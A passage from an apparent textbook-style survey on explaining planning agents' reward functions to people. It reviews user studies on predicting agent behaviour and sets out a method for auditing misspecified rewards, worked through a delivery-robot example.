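One experiment used a grid of 25 squares, each with its own reward, and the other used coloured samples whose reward depended on how much blue they contained. Each had 45 participants after exclusions. Every participant saw a grouping, drawn as a heat map of one to eight regions, for each of two reward functions. They then ranked features by importance, drew the best path and filled in a standard workload questionnaire. These are the rank correlations, where −1 or +1 would mean a perfect relationship:

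| Reward function | Ranking score and distortion | Path score and distortion | Workload and complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, changing smoothly | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 (not significant) |
| Grid, random | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Colours, changing smoothly | −0.47 | Not significant | 0.24 (not significant) |
| Colours, changing in steps | −0.40 | Not significant | 0.18 (not significant) |

When the researchers combined the two reward functions within each experiment and accounted for differences between people, workload did rise significantly with complexity in both experiments. The clearest result is the effect of distortion on people's rankings, but the correlation of −0.97 is so strong that participants may have just read the order off the heat map. If so, the correlation reflects how much information the heat map contained rather than how much people learned from it.

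The path scores better reflect what a user has to do. On the grid, the heat map covered the same squares participants had to cross. In the colour experiment, they had to look up each sample's reward on a separate chart before planning a path, and less distortion no longer led to significantly better paths. Sanneman and colleagues attribute this to the extra step and to lucky guesses, since some people found the best path with a completely uninformative explanation. A designer who groups rewards by place should therefore draw the groups on the map the user already works with.

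Sanneman and colleagues propose deciding how much workload the user can bear, finding the corresponding complexity, and then choosing the groups with the least distortion. Their exact method is slow with many inputs. Low distortion also doesn't guarantee correct predictions, because distortion averages errors over all inputs, and a close decision can depend on just one. In the best two-group description of the rooms, the penalty for an office appears to be 4 points instead of 5. The route through two offices then totals −13, the same as the outside path, so the employee can no longer tell which the robot will take.

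## Testing whether people can predict the planner

Forward prediction tests whether an employee who has read the delivery robot's three weights, or watched a dozen of its trips, can say where it will go next. The tester describes a situation the employee has not seen, asks which route the robot will take, and then reveals the answer.

Many researchers ask people for their opinion instead. *CausalXRL* (2026), for example, had participants rate the statement "I feel I can anticipate the agents' next moves". Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, object that such ratings record what people think of an explanation rather than what they can do with it. The ratings may also depend on the wording of the question and on who answers it. They compare several tests that have right and wrong answers:

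| Test | Question about the delivery robot | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Next action | Which way will it go from here? | People can often guess, and one action reveals little about a long task |
| Goal | Which of these reward functions does it maximise? | The tester needs a separate agent for each one |
| Sub-goal | What is it trying to reach first? | Researchers have no agreed definition of a sub-goal |
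| Counterfactual | What would have to change for it to take the hall? | The smallest sufficient change is slow to compute |

### Designing the test

In the next-action test that Gyevnar and Towers describe, people see an explanation of an agent's decision and then say what the agent does in that same situation. An explanation that names the action would give the answer away, and so would a chart of action values, since the best action has the highest total. Explaining some decisions and testing people on others avoids this problem. It is also closer to what the employee needs, because the employee has to predict tomorrow's trips without seeing explanations of them.

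For the delivery robot, a test could work like this:

1. Assign people at random to two groups. Both watch the same trips for the same length of time, and one group also reads an explanation of each trip.
2. Describe new situations without any explanation. For each one, ask people which route the robot will take and how confident they are.
3. Ask people to describe how the robot decides. Raters who do not know anyone's group score the descriptions.
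4. Compare the groups on prediction, description and confidence separately.

The group that sees only behaviour is necessary because people learn a good deal just from watching the robot. In Huang and colleagues' motorway study, people learned almost as much from random examples of the car's driving as from carefully chosen ones. Without such a group, a tester would credit the explanation with what people learned from the trips. Gyevnar and Towers recommend including a group without explanations in every study, partly to show how well people do by guessing.

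Not all recent studies include a control condition without explanations. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) uses a good measure, the number of prediction questions that people answer correctly, and reports it separately for each type of question. But each participant used the new explanations in one trial and those of an older method in the other. The comparison can show which method is better, but not whether either is better than just watching the agents.

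The choice of test cases matters as much as the choice of groups. If eight of ten test trips take place at the busiest time of day, someone who has concluded that the robot always goes outside will get 80% right. The tester should include situations in which the likely wrong rules fail:

| Test case | Robot's route | "It always goes outside" | "It takes the quickest route without private rooms" |
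|---|---|---|---|
| Busy midday | Outside path | Right | Wrong |
| Night | Hall | Wrong | Right |
| Busy midday, outside path blocked | Hall | No prediction | Right |
| Outside path blocked, 0.6 expected collisions in the hall | Offices | No prediction | Wrong |

In the last case, the hall route totals −18 and the office route −15, so the robot enters two private rooms, which it has not done on any trip the employee has watched. Only someone who can weigh collisions against privacy will predict this. The tester should report what each simple rule and random guessing would have scored.

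The test also needs enough answers. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% correct, at the usual significance level of 0.05, requires about 385 answers per group, or about 40 people answering ten questions each. The test needs more people if some are consistently better than others, because each person's answers are then correlated.

Description and prediction need separate scores because a person can be good at one and poor at the other. Sanneman's factor analysis of reward understanding also suggests this. Confidence matters because people act on their beliefs. Gyevnar and Towers point out that someone with strong but wrong beliefs about an agent may do worse than someone who received no explanation.

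### Describing the agent and predicting it

Anderson and colleagues used a similar design in their strategy-game study, in which few participants noticed the fault that exploration had left in the agent's values. They recruited 124 people at Oregon State University and excluded computer science students and anyone who had taken a course on AI. Most participants (97) had played at least ten hours of strategy games of this type.

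All four groups saw the game, the agent's actions and its score. The control group saw nothing else. A second group also saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the input that most affect the network's output. A third group also saw reward bars, which show the value of each component for each action. The fourth group saw both maps and bars.

At each of 14 decisions, participants looked at the map and predicted which of the four quadrants the agent would attack. They then saw what it did, together with their group's explanation, so an explanation could help only with later decisions. At the end of the session, participants described how the agent made its decisions. The researchers scored these descriptions on four basic ideas worth 25% each, with small additions for further insights and deductions for errors.

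Reward bars improved the descriptions. People who saw them, with or without saliency maps, scored higher than those who did not (p = 0.012). The group with both bars and maps scored higher than the control group (p = 0.005), and Anderson and colleagues conclude that both were needed for a significant improvement over the control. The effect of saliency maps across all groups was weaker (p = 0.086).

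Some of the improvement may have come from the instructions. One of the four basic ideas was that the agent maximises its score, and 36 of the 46 people who mentioned this had seen reward bars. The tutorial had introduced the bars as the AI's prediction of its future score, so these participants had already heard much of the right answer. Some people who saw bars also had subtler insights, such as that the agent cared about later rounds as well as the present one, but only 13 people in the whole study mentioned that one.

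The predictions did not improve in the same way. No group predicted best throughout, and none got better over the 14 decisions. Results depended mostly on the decision:

| Decisions | Result |
|---|---|
| 2, 3, 5 and 13 | At least 75% of the control group predicted correctly |
| 4 | 77% of all participants were wrong |
| 10 and 12 | No group did better than the 25% expected from guessing |
| 6, 9 and 11 | The group with both explanations did worst and the control group did best |

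At decision 4, the agent attacked an enemy fort although an enemy tank was threatening a friend. Most people expected it to attack the tank, because the tank was weak or the friend was in danger. Of those who predicted correctly, 68% had seen reward bars, which showed what people needed to know here. One of them explained that destroying a fort earned more points than destroying a tank.

At decision 10, by contrast, everyone who saw only reward bars was wrong. If about 30 people guessed randomly among four quadrants, they would all be wrong less than once in 5,000 tries, so the participants must have shared a wrong rule. One expected the agent to attack the weakest of three large forts. Anderson and colleagues think the group missed how much the agent's own health mattered, which the saliency maps would have shown. Health affected which attacks the agent could survive, and so which rewards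 it could still collect, but none of the six reward bars was labelled as the agent's own health.

The results for decisions 6, 9 and 11 suggest that the group with both explanations had too much information. At decision 6, a participant in the control group correctly predicted that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health. A participant with both explanations tried to combine the agent's health, the difference between friends and enemies, and the strength of each enemy, and chose the wrong quadrant. Another complained that it was "confusing all around" to find the main factor.

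These three decisions are weak evidence by themselves. If the four groups were equally good, chance would still put one particular group last and another particular group first on at least three of the 14 decisions in about one experiment in ten. With 31 people in each group, a single decision can reliably reveal only gaps of about 35 percentage points or more. The timing data make overload more plausible. At every decision, people with both explanations took longer than the control group's time plus the extra time for maps and the extra time for bars. They also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

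Bars helped when people had misjudged what the agent valued, but not when they had overlooked how its health would affect later rounds. An average over all 14 decisions would have hidden most of this difference. A tester should therefore decide in advance what each test case requires people to know, and report results for each case as well as for all cases together.

### Ranking an agent's priorities

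In other studies, participants judge what an agent values rather than predict what it will do. Septon and colleagues ran one study with their driving agents (127 participants after exclusions) and another with their Ms. Pac-Man agents (159 participants). For each pair of reward components, such as speed and changing lanes, participants said which one the agent prioritized or that it was indifferent between them. Some participants saw component values for selected situations, while the others saw short videos without those values.

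People who saw component values gave better rankings in both studies. In the driving study, both groups that saw them did better than both groups that did not (p between 0.014 and 0.018), and in the Ms. Pac-Man study the difference was clearer (p < 0.001). In the Ms. Pac-Man study, choosing important situations rather than ones the agent often met helped people who saw only videos, but in the driving study this choice made no significant difference.

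One driving agent had fairly close priorities, earning 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. These are the shares of correct answers for that agent:

| Situations shown | Videos only | Component values |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 18% | 44% |
| Important | 26% | 55% |

Random guessing among the three answers would give 33%, so the videos seem to have misled people about this agent. Participants who saw component values ranked the priorities more accurately than those who saw videos of important situations, but they were no more confident or satisfied.

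Septon and colleagues concede that reward decomposition may have been "too suited" to the task, and offer this as a reason why the choice of situations added so little. It also limits what the study shows about prediction. The bars were labeled with the components named in the questions, so participants could answer by finding the tallest bar. In the Ms. Pac-Man study, the chart showed only the action the agent had chosen, so people could not see how close the alternatives were.

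Someone who ranks the agent's priorities correctly may still be unable to predict its next action. Suppose a driver knows that the agent values speed above changing lanes, and changing lanes above keeping right. If there is a slow car ahead and a gap in the left lane, the same ranking could lead the agent to overtake, or to wait because the gap is too small and a crash would end all its rewards.

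Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, tried to show people more of what follows from an action. At each situation in a simulated drive, their program does the following:

1. Record the agent's best action and its second-best action.
2. Force the second-best action, then let the agent follow its usual policy for seven steps.
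3. Show this drive and the real one in the same video, with the alternative car as a red rectangle.

From these pairs, the program selects the situations in which the two cars end up in positions whose values differ most. The researchers had first tried picking situations with a large gap between action values, but the agent corrected the forced action at once, and the two drives looked almost the same. A robot that turns around just inside the hall raises the same problem, so a user's foil may need several forced actions.

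Participants again judged which of two components the agent cared about more. In the first study, each of 115 people saw one type of explanation, and in the second, each of 49 people saw three types. These are the average shares of correct answers:

| Explanation | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Videos of selected situations | 0.31 | |
| Counterfactual videos | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Component values | 0.45 | 0.48 |
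| Counterfactual videos and component values | 0.64 | 0.63 |

In both studies, the bars and video together were significantly better than either alone. Participants in the second study always saw the combination last, when they had had more practice, but the first study didn't have this problem and gave almost the same result. The combination probably helps because the bars show the rewards the agent expects, while the video shows the events that would produce them.

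It is less clear how much the single explanations improved on guessing. Amitai and colleagues describe them as better than random. A score of 0.45 would be better than random if the questions had three possible answers, as in Septon and colleagues' study. But the sample question Amitai and colleagues give offers only two components, and with two answers the same score would be worse than guessing.

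The participants did not notice how much the combination helped them. In the second study, 53% ranked it last of the three, and 57% ranked the counterfactual videos first, although participants scored lowest with those videos. In the first study, people who saw only the videos of selected situations were the most satisfied, even though they gave the fewest right answers. The difference in satisfaction was not significant, but a researcher who measured only satisfaction would have had no reason to prefer the combination.

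### Confidence without accuracy

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, measured how well people's confidence matched their accuracy. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents, rewarding one for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for surviving, and one for losing a life as fast as possible. One hundred people each answered 16 questions. For each question, they saw a game position and one of four types of explanation, chose the agent's goal from these four goals, and rated their confidence.

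| Explanation | Correct answers | Answers marked "confident" or "very confident" | Correct among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar position | 53.0% | 68% | 57% |
| Forecast of the next 40 rewards | 34.9% | 45% | 37% |
| Sentence naming the next action | 28.7% | 55% | 28% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% |

Random guessing would give 25% accuracy. With the sentence or the saliency map, people were confident in about half their answers, and those answers were hardly better than guesses. Accuracy generally rose with confidence only with the video. People's ratings of how well they had understood an explanation did not correlate with how many goals they identified.

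The forecast breaks action values down by time, a method some of the same researchers had introduced a year earlier. It worked for only one of the four goals, losing a life. People recognised the agent with that goal about half the time, because it was the only one with negative rewards, but their answers for the other three goals were close to guessing. They could tell when the forecast was negative, but not which goal would produce a given pattern of positive rewards. Several participants said they found the explanations or the task confusing, so a better introduction might have raised the scores.

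The study had no group without explanations. The sentence naming the next action comes close, and Gyevnar and Towers suggest using such a sentence as a baseline. Compared with that baseline, the video of actual behaviour helped far more than the forecast of rewards. But people in this study had to infer the reward from an explanation of behaviour. The forecast might help more in the reverse task, where people know the reward and have to predict what the agent will do.

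Confidence can also rise without a matching rise in accuracy when people predict behaviour. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 participants predicted how a language model would answer follow-up questions, first without and then with the model's explanation of an earlier answer. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. A language model is not a planner with an explicit reward, so the effect may differ in size for planners. A tester can detect such a gap only by recording both confidence and accuracy for every answer.

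### Why knowing the reward is not enough

A planner's action depends on its reward function, its transition model, the current state and the calculation that combines them, so a person who knows only the reward function is missing the other three.

The Ms. Pac-Man agents of Septon and colleagues are a clear example. Someone who read the rewards of the unweighted agent, in the first row below, would expect it to hunt ghosts. As mentioned earlier, it went for normal pills instead, because there are so many of them. To get agents with other preferences, the researchers multiplied the rewards by different weights:

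| Normal pill | Power pill | First blue ghost | What the agent preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 20 | Normal pills, then power pills, then ghosts |
| 0.01 | 5 | 0.2 | Power pills, then normal pills and ghosts equally |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 200 | Ghosts, then normal pills, then power pills |

None of these orders matches the order of the rewards. The second agent was indifferent between normal pills and ghosts, although the first ghost earned 20 times as much. The third agent earned at least 2,000 times as much for a ghost as for a normal pill, but the values of the two components were close. At most about 31% of participants in any group correctly identified ghosts as this agent's priority.

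The lowest reward can determine the agent's choice if the agent can collect it often enough. Suppose one corridor leads past 30 normal pills, and another leads to a power pill, after which Ms. Pac-Man has a one in five chance of catching a ghost. With the unweighted rewards, the first corridor is worth 30 points and the second is worth 5 + 0.2 × 20 = 9. To predict the agent's choice, a person has to count the pills and estimate the chance of catching the ghost, and neither number is in the reward list.

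The transition model is often harder to learn than the reward. The delivery robot's reward has three weights, but its transition model needs a separate collision rate for each route and time of day. The employee may learn some of these rates by walking through the building. If the planner also uses a rate that nobody can observe directly, such as the chance that a door will be locked, the explanation has to supply it.

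A person who knows both parts still has to do the planner's calculation. Suppose the robot can now look into the hall from the door. On half of all middays the hall is nearly empty, with 0.05 expected collisions, and on the other half it is packed, with 0.75, so the average is still 0.4. If the robot turns back at the door, it loses two minutes and then takes the outside path.

| What the robot finds | Chance | Drive through | Turn back and go outside |
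|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly empty hall | 1/2 | −7 | −15 |
| Packed hall | 1/2 | −21 | −15 |

An employee who knows all the weights and the average collision rate will still rate the hall at −14 and the outside path at −13, and predict that the robot goes outside. But the robot can drive through the hall when it is nearly empty (−7) and turn back when it is packed (−15). Going to the door is therefore worth (−7 − 15) ÷ 2 = −11, so the robot heads for the hall.

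The employee has compared routes, but the planner compares policies, which specify an action for each thing the robot might find. One door requires two choices, one for each condition of the hall. Ten doors require 20 choices, which can be combined in over a million ways. Nobody can compare that many policies by hand, so people who have to predict the robot need shortcuts that are accurate enough, such as "it checks the hall first and goes through if there is nobody in the way". The weights alone don't suggest this rule, but an explanation could state it, and a forward prediction test would show whether people apply it in the right situations.

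A failed prediction can therefore have several causes, which the tester can distinguish by asking further questions. The tester can ask people to state the weights and collision rates, then show them both and repeat the prediction question. If they now succeed, they lacked a fact. If they still fail, they need help with the calculation rather than another list of weights.

### Judging behaviour from a formal specification

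Experiments with formal specifications show that people find it hard to work out behaviour from an exact rule. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested this with signal temporal logic (STL), a language for stating what a system must do and when. For example, an STL specification might require a robot to reach a flag within 30 steps and never be next to an opponent.

A specification divides behaviour into what it permits and what it forbids. A reward function gives every behaviour a score, and the planner picks the one with the highest score. For example, the rule "arrive within 12 minutes and enter no private room" permits both the hall and the outside path at any time of day. Someone who knows this rule can predict that the robot won't go through the offices, but not which of the other two routes it will take. The reward function determines the route, but only after someone has weighed minutes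 against collisions.

Each of the 62 participants judged 30 cases from a simple game of capture the flag in which opponents never moved. In each case, they saw a starting position and a specification for the blue team, and had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win. They could answer that the specification was valid, that it was invalid because at least one permitted plan could lose, or that it was invalid because no plan could satisfy it.

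On average, participants got 45% right, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three answers would give 33%. But half of the specifications were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%.

Participants did lean towards that answer. They were usually right about valid specifications but usually wrong about those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped after finding one winning plan, when they needed to look for a losing one. An employee could make a similar mistake with the delivery robot by imagining one trip where the weights lead to a sensible route and assuming the same will happen on other trips.

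Participants preferred an English translation of the symbols, but neither the translation nor a decision tree significantly improved accuracy, so the difficulty was not just the notation. People who were familiar with formal methods did somewhat better, but they were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed people could interpret such specifications, and found that none had tested the claim with human participants.

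In *STL*, a follow-up from the same laboratory, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to help people by having them work through examples. Two of the three groups had to draw three permitted winning paths before calling a specification valid, or one permitted losing path before calling it invalid. For one of these two groups, a program also checked that each path obeyed the specification.

| Group | Correct answers |
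|---|---|
| No drawing | 62% |
| Drawing without feedback | 66% |
| Drawing with feedback | 67% |

The differences between the groups were not significant. The follow-up offered only two answers, so guessing would score 50% on average, and all three groups did better than that. Its overall average of 65% is therefore not directly comparable with the earlier 45%. The 65% is 30% of the way from guessing to a perfect score, while the 45% is about 18% of the way. This comparison is still rough, because the 55 participants in the follow-up judged longer specifications and used a different version of the game.

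Drawing three winning paths is also a poor way to check that no losing path exists. Hurley and colleagues acknowledge that it is not an exhaustive search. A person who draws three similar paths may become more certain of a wrong answer, so requiring everyone to look for a losing path might have worked better.

These percentages do not carry over to reward functions, because judging a specification means considering every permitted plan, while predicting a planner means finding the best one. But the game was easier in that it involved no probabilities or trade-offs. Moreover, Sanneman and Shah found that people could use a full list of features and weights. Still, the experiments show that people can be unable to say what behaviour a rule allows, even when the rule is exact, complete and written in plain English.

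Siu and colleagues propose asking people which of several specifications is valid, because people tend to say yes when asked about just one. For the same reason, a tester should ask which route the delivery robot will take, rather than whether it will take the outside path.

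## Auditing the planner through its reward

People's tendency to say yes is a particular problem in an audit, where someone has to notice that the planner is maximising the wrong objective. Sukkerd and colleagues tested whether explanations help with this in a user study of their foil-generation method.

### Recognising a plan made for other priorities

Participants supervised a simulated delivery robot. Each received prices for travel time (such as $1 per second), collisions and intrusiveness, and had to treat these prices as their own. They then saw three plans on maps and judged whether each was the best available at those prices. The robot had planned with the participant's prices in half of the scenarios, so its plan was the best, and with different prices drawn at random in the other half.

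Everyone saw each plan's travel time, expected collisions and intrusiveness. One group also saw the program's explanations, which presented one to three alternatives to each plan. The researchers recruited 106 people on Mechanical Turk and excluded seven who could not work out a plan's total cost or who failed an easy check question. That left 49 people without explanations and 50 with them, who together gave 297 answers.

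Explanations multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 3.8 (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 7.1), and a misaligned plan multiplied them by 0.36 (0.19 to 0.70). The odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Sukkerd and colleagues describe people with explanations as "3.8 times more likely to be correct", but an odds ratio does not mean that. The coefficients of their regression give the probabilities for a typical participant and question:

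$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}, \qquad x = 0.75 + 1.34\,[\text{explanations}] - 1.01\,[\text{misaligned}]$$

Each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. For a misaligned plan without explanations, $x = -0.26$ and $p$ is about 44%.

| Robot's plan | Correct without explanations | Correct with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned with the participant's prices | 68% | 89% |
| Misaligned | 44% | 75% |

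Explanations therefore made a correct answer on misaligned plans about 1.7 times as likely, which is still a large improvement. Without explanations, a typical participant would approve 68% of the aligned plans and 56% of the misaligned ones, so their approval would be weak evidence that a plan was aligned. With explanations, they would approve 89% and 25%.

Explanations also raised confidence by 0.42 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Confidence did not detectably differ between misaligned and aligned plans (p = 0.89). So although people without explanations were wrong about most misaligned plans, they were about as confident as when the plan suited them.

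The task was easier than a real audit in one respect, because participants had exact preferences. Few people could say how many minutes of delay are as bad as one collision, and without such a figure the participants could not have compared the totals.

The study also doesn't show that participants understood the robot's objective. For example, when the mistyped collision penalty of 2 sends the delivery robot through the crowded hall, the explanation would present the outside path as an alternative. Someone who counts a collision as 20 points will rate that path higher and reject the hall without knowing anything about the robot's weights. Seeing a better alternative may have helped participants in the same way. A third group that saw the alternatives without the robot's reasons for rejecting them would have separated the effect of the alternatives from the effect of the reasons.

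### An audit in five steps

Someone who has found one bad plan still has to find the fault behind it and any faults that this trip did not reveal. Suppose that the delivery robot's designer, besides mistyping the collision penalty, has forgotten that parcels can get wet on the outside path. On a rainy day a parcel has a 60% chance of getting wet there, and a wet parcel ought to lose 10 points. The outside path should then total −13 − 6 = −19 at a rainy midday, so the hall, at −14, should be the best route. An auditor could look for both faults in this order:

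1. Read the reward components and look for omissions.
2. Calculate the component values in chosen situations.
3. Ask about foils.
4. Vary the weights.
5. Test situations in which a missing component would matter.

Reading the reward function takes the least time. The auditor can turn the weights into rates of exchange. For example, a seemingly harmless penalty of 2 points means that the robot would accept a collision to save just over two minutes. The auditor should also list the outcomes that people in the building would complain about and look for a component that covers each one. Someone other than the designer should write this list, since the designer has already overlooked the rain. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) offers eight simple sanity checks for finding common flaws in a reward function and applies them to rewards from published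 research on self-driving cars. Reading can reveal typing errors, wrong signs and any omission the auditor thinks of, but not the behaviour that the reward function leads to.

Component values show part of that behaviour. Suppose the chart gives the expected number of collisions beside the collision bar. With the mistyped penalty, the auditor would see that four collisions in ten trips make up only about an eighth of the hall's total, which looks wrong even to someone who doesn't know the correct penalty. The auditor should include both busy and quiet times, and both short and long trips, because a small reward can dominate when the planner collects it often.

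This step cannot reveal the missing penalty for wet parcels. The bars add up to the planner's total by construction, so the chart for a rainy trip looks as complete as the chart for a dry one. If the transition model predicts wet parcels, the program can also report how many to expect, even though the reward function does not include them.

### Choosing foils and ranking trips

Asking "why not the outside path?" reveals the mistyped penalty, because the answer is that 0.35 fewer collisions are not worth six extra minutes. Auditors should choose some foils themselves, because a program that generates alternatives selects them using the planner's own weights. Suppose the designer has also typed a room penalty of 1 instead of 5. The robot still takes the hall, which now totals −6.8, against −7 for the offices and −12.1 for the outside path. When the method of Sukkerd and colleagues looks for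 a route with fewer collisions, it picks the offices, because the penalty for two private rooms is now smaller than the penalty for the outside path's seven extra minutes. An auditor who uses the right weights rates the offices at −15 and the hall at −14, and approves the hall without being shown the outside path, which is better at −13.

An auditor can compare several routes at once by ranking them before seeing the planner's totals. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn this comparison into a score, the trajectory alignment coefficient. If $P$ is the number of pairs of trips that the person and the reward function rank in the same order, and $Q$ the number they rank in opposite orders, the score without ties is

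$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{P + Q}$$

The score runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones, and the full formula adjusts for ties. At a dry midday, the auditor ranks the outside path first, the hall second and the offices third. If only the collision penalty is mistyped, the reward function ranks the hall above the outside path. Two of the three pairs then agree and one disagrees, so the score is (2 − 1)/3, or 1/3. Correcting the penalty raises the score to 1.

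The score covers only the trips that the person has ranked, so a perfect score on dry days does not show that the reward function allows for rain. Suppose the auditor also ranks the routes for a rainy midday, with the hall first, the offices second and the outside path last. The corrected reward function still puts the outside path first, so it matches the auditor's ranking on only one of the three pairs. Over both days, four pairs match and two do not, and the score falls back to 1/3.

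Muslimani and colleagues tested the score with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, who selected reward functions to match a stakeholder's preferences. Seeing the score alongside the reward functions, rather than the reward functions alone, made them 41% more likely to choose one that produced a good policy and cut their reported workload by a factor of 1.5. The study was small, and participants chose between reward functions rather than writing their own.

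A follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), studied practitioners tuning a reward function by hand. The score helped them too, but the work still took substantial effort, and participants went through 40 iterations of their designs. Someone who adjusts a reward function that many times to raise its score may overfit it to the ranked trips, so an auditor should hold back some rankings and use them only for the final check.

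### Varying weights and testing for omissions

By varying the weights, an auditor can find which decisions depend on a weight that nobody has justified, but not which weight is right. At a busy midday, the robot takes the hall for any collision penalty below 17.1, so its route is the same whether the penalty is 2 or 15.

A missing component in effect has a weight of zero, but it isn't on the list of weights to vary. The auditor can add it. Suppose the designer has corrected the collision penalty and the auditor adds a penalty $w$ for a wet parcel. On a rainy day the outside path then totals $-13 - 0.6w$, which falls below the hall's −14 when $w$ exceeds about 1.7. Anyone who would accept a two-minute delay to avoid a wet parcel should therefore object to leaving out this penalty.

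In the last step, the auditor works backwards from a bad outcome to a situation in which the planner is likely to cause it, then checks what the planner does there. If the bad outcome is wet parcels, one such situation is a rainy midday. While the collision penalty is 2, the robot takes the hall in all weather and the parcels stay dry. Once the penalty is corrected, the robot goes outside and the parcels get wet. The auditor should therefore repeat the tests after every correction, including those the planner has already passed.

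Even this step depends on what the model contains. If the transition model leaves out rain, no simulated parcel will get wet, so adding a penalty for wet parcels will change nothing. The auditor then needs records of real trips, or someone who has carried parcels along that path.

### How experts write wrong rewards

Experts often make errors of this kind even on much simpler tasks. Booth, Knox and colleagues, in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, asked 30 reinforcement learning practitioners to train an agent for a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should avoid hunger for as many of its 200 steps as possible. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The reward function was just four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not.

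Of the 30 experts, 53% wrote a reward function whose optimal policy differed significantly from what they intended. Booth and colleagues found that the experts typically judged how good each situation was in itself, whereas the agent maximises the total over time. For example, an expert might choose these numbers:

| Situation | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Fed and not thirsty | 1 |
| Fed but thirsty | 0.8 |
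| Hungry but not thirsty | 0.7 |
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 |

The order looks sensible, but the optimal agent never eats if the food is six steps from the water and thirst returns exactly ten steps after a drink. On a round trip from the water, the agent walks for six steps (4.2 points), eats for four (4 points), is fed but thirsty for one (0.8 points), and is hungry and thirsty for the remaining five (0 points). That makes 9 points in 16 steps. If it stays at the water and keeps drinking, it earns 16 × 0.7 = 11.2 points.

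An auditor who reads the four numbers one at a time will probably make the same mistake as the expert who wrote them. Adding up the rewards for a few complete plans, including low-effort ones such as standing still, would reveal the mistake.

In a separate survey, 92% of 24 experts said they had designed their latest reward function by trial and error, adjusting it until the trained agent behaved well. Trial and error can fit the reward function to the training method. In the grid-world study, 68% of the experts overfitted their reward functions to the learning algorithm or its settings. Booth and colleagues also ranked thousands of reward functions in simulation. When they changed the algorithm, the learning rate or the discount factor, the rankings before and after the change were largely uncorrelated.

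Good behaviour from one trained agent is weak evidence that its reward function is right, because the agent may have failed to discover that a bad policy, such as drinking all day, earns more reward. A planner that finds the optimal policy would expose this fault at once, so planning is a stricter test of a reward function when the problem is small enough to solve optimally. The optimal policy also depends on the discount factor, so changing the discount factor calls for a new audit.

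### Omissions caused by a wrong belief

A designer may also leave out a penalty because they think the outcome is impossible. If the robot's designer believes the outside path has a roof, a penalty for wet parcels seems pointless. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) bases its definition of a misspecified reward function on such cases. It represents each of the user's expectations as a limit on an occupancy frequency, such as zero visits to any state with a wet parcel. A reward function is misspecified if the user believes it will lead to behaviour that meets these expectations, but some policy that is optimal in the planner's model breaks one of them.

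By this definition, a reward function can be right in the user's model and wrong in the planner's. Mechergui and Sreedharan also prove that sometimes no reward function is right in both. In their example, one switch leads to a safe state and another to an unsafe one, and the supervisor has mixed up the switches. Any reward function that seems correct to the supervisor makes the robot press the wrong switch.

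The example depends on the robot earning its reward for pressing a switch, since it can do nothing more once it reaches either state. A reward for reaching the safe state would work in both models. Designers therefore have a practical reason to attach rewards to outcomes, such as collisions and wet parcels, rather than to the actions they expect to cause or prevent them.

Their algorithm uses the written reward function as evidence of what the user expects:

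1. In the user's model, find the states that no optimal policy visits, which the user may want to avoid, and the states that every optimal policy visits, which the user may want to reach.
2. In the planner's model, look for a policy that avoids all of the former and visits all of the latter.
3. If there is none, ask the user about the states that stand in the way, with questions such as "Do I need to avoid this?"
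4. Update the two sets and search again, until a policy meets the remaining requirements or the program can show that none does.

In the designer's model, the delivery robot with the corrected collision penalty takes the outside path and the parcel stays dry. In the planner's model, the parcel may get wet on the same trip if it rains, so the program asks the designer whether that outcome must be avoided. The designer doesn't have to think of rain, because the question comes from the difference between the two models.

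Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm on five kinds of grid world with up to 144 squares. It needed at most about 14 questions on average and always took less than five minutes. They compared it with a simplified version of inverse reward design, which treats the written reward function as a clue to the true one. In almost every setting, this baseline violated an average of at least one expectation. But the baseline left out the original method's computationally intensive inference step, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the full method would perform.

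The program also started with an exact copy of the user's model and got its answers from a simulated user who never made a mistake. The approach does not deal with errors in writing down the reward function, such as the mistyped 2, so it complements reading the weights rather than replacing it.

### Rewards learned from data

An auditor cannot read the components of a reward function if it is a neural network trained on human choices. Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, in *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment*, give the example of a self-driving car that learns from drivers who stop for people walking dogs. Several reward functions fit this data. The car might learn to stop for people only, for people with dogs, for people or dogs, or for any object, including a plastic bag. If the data contains no dogs on their own, more data from the same source won't settle which is right.

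A tester could ask a car's planning program to explain its reward in a familiar situation. For a person with dogs, the program might attribute 0.5 of the reward to the combination, 0.25 to the person and only 0.15 to the dogs. The tester can then see that the program would give little weight to a dog on its own, even though neither the tester nor the car has encountered that case. If the tester rejects the explanation, the program offers one from another candidate reward function and asks which is better. It then discards the candidates that conflict with the answer.

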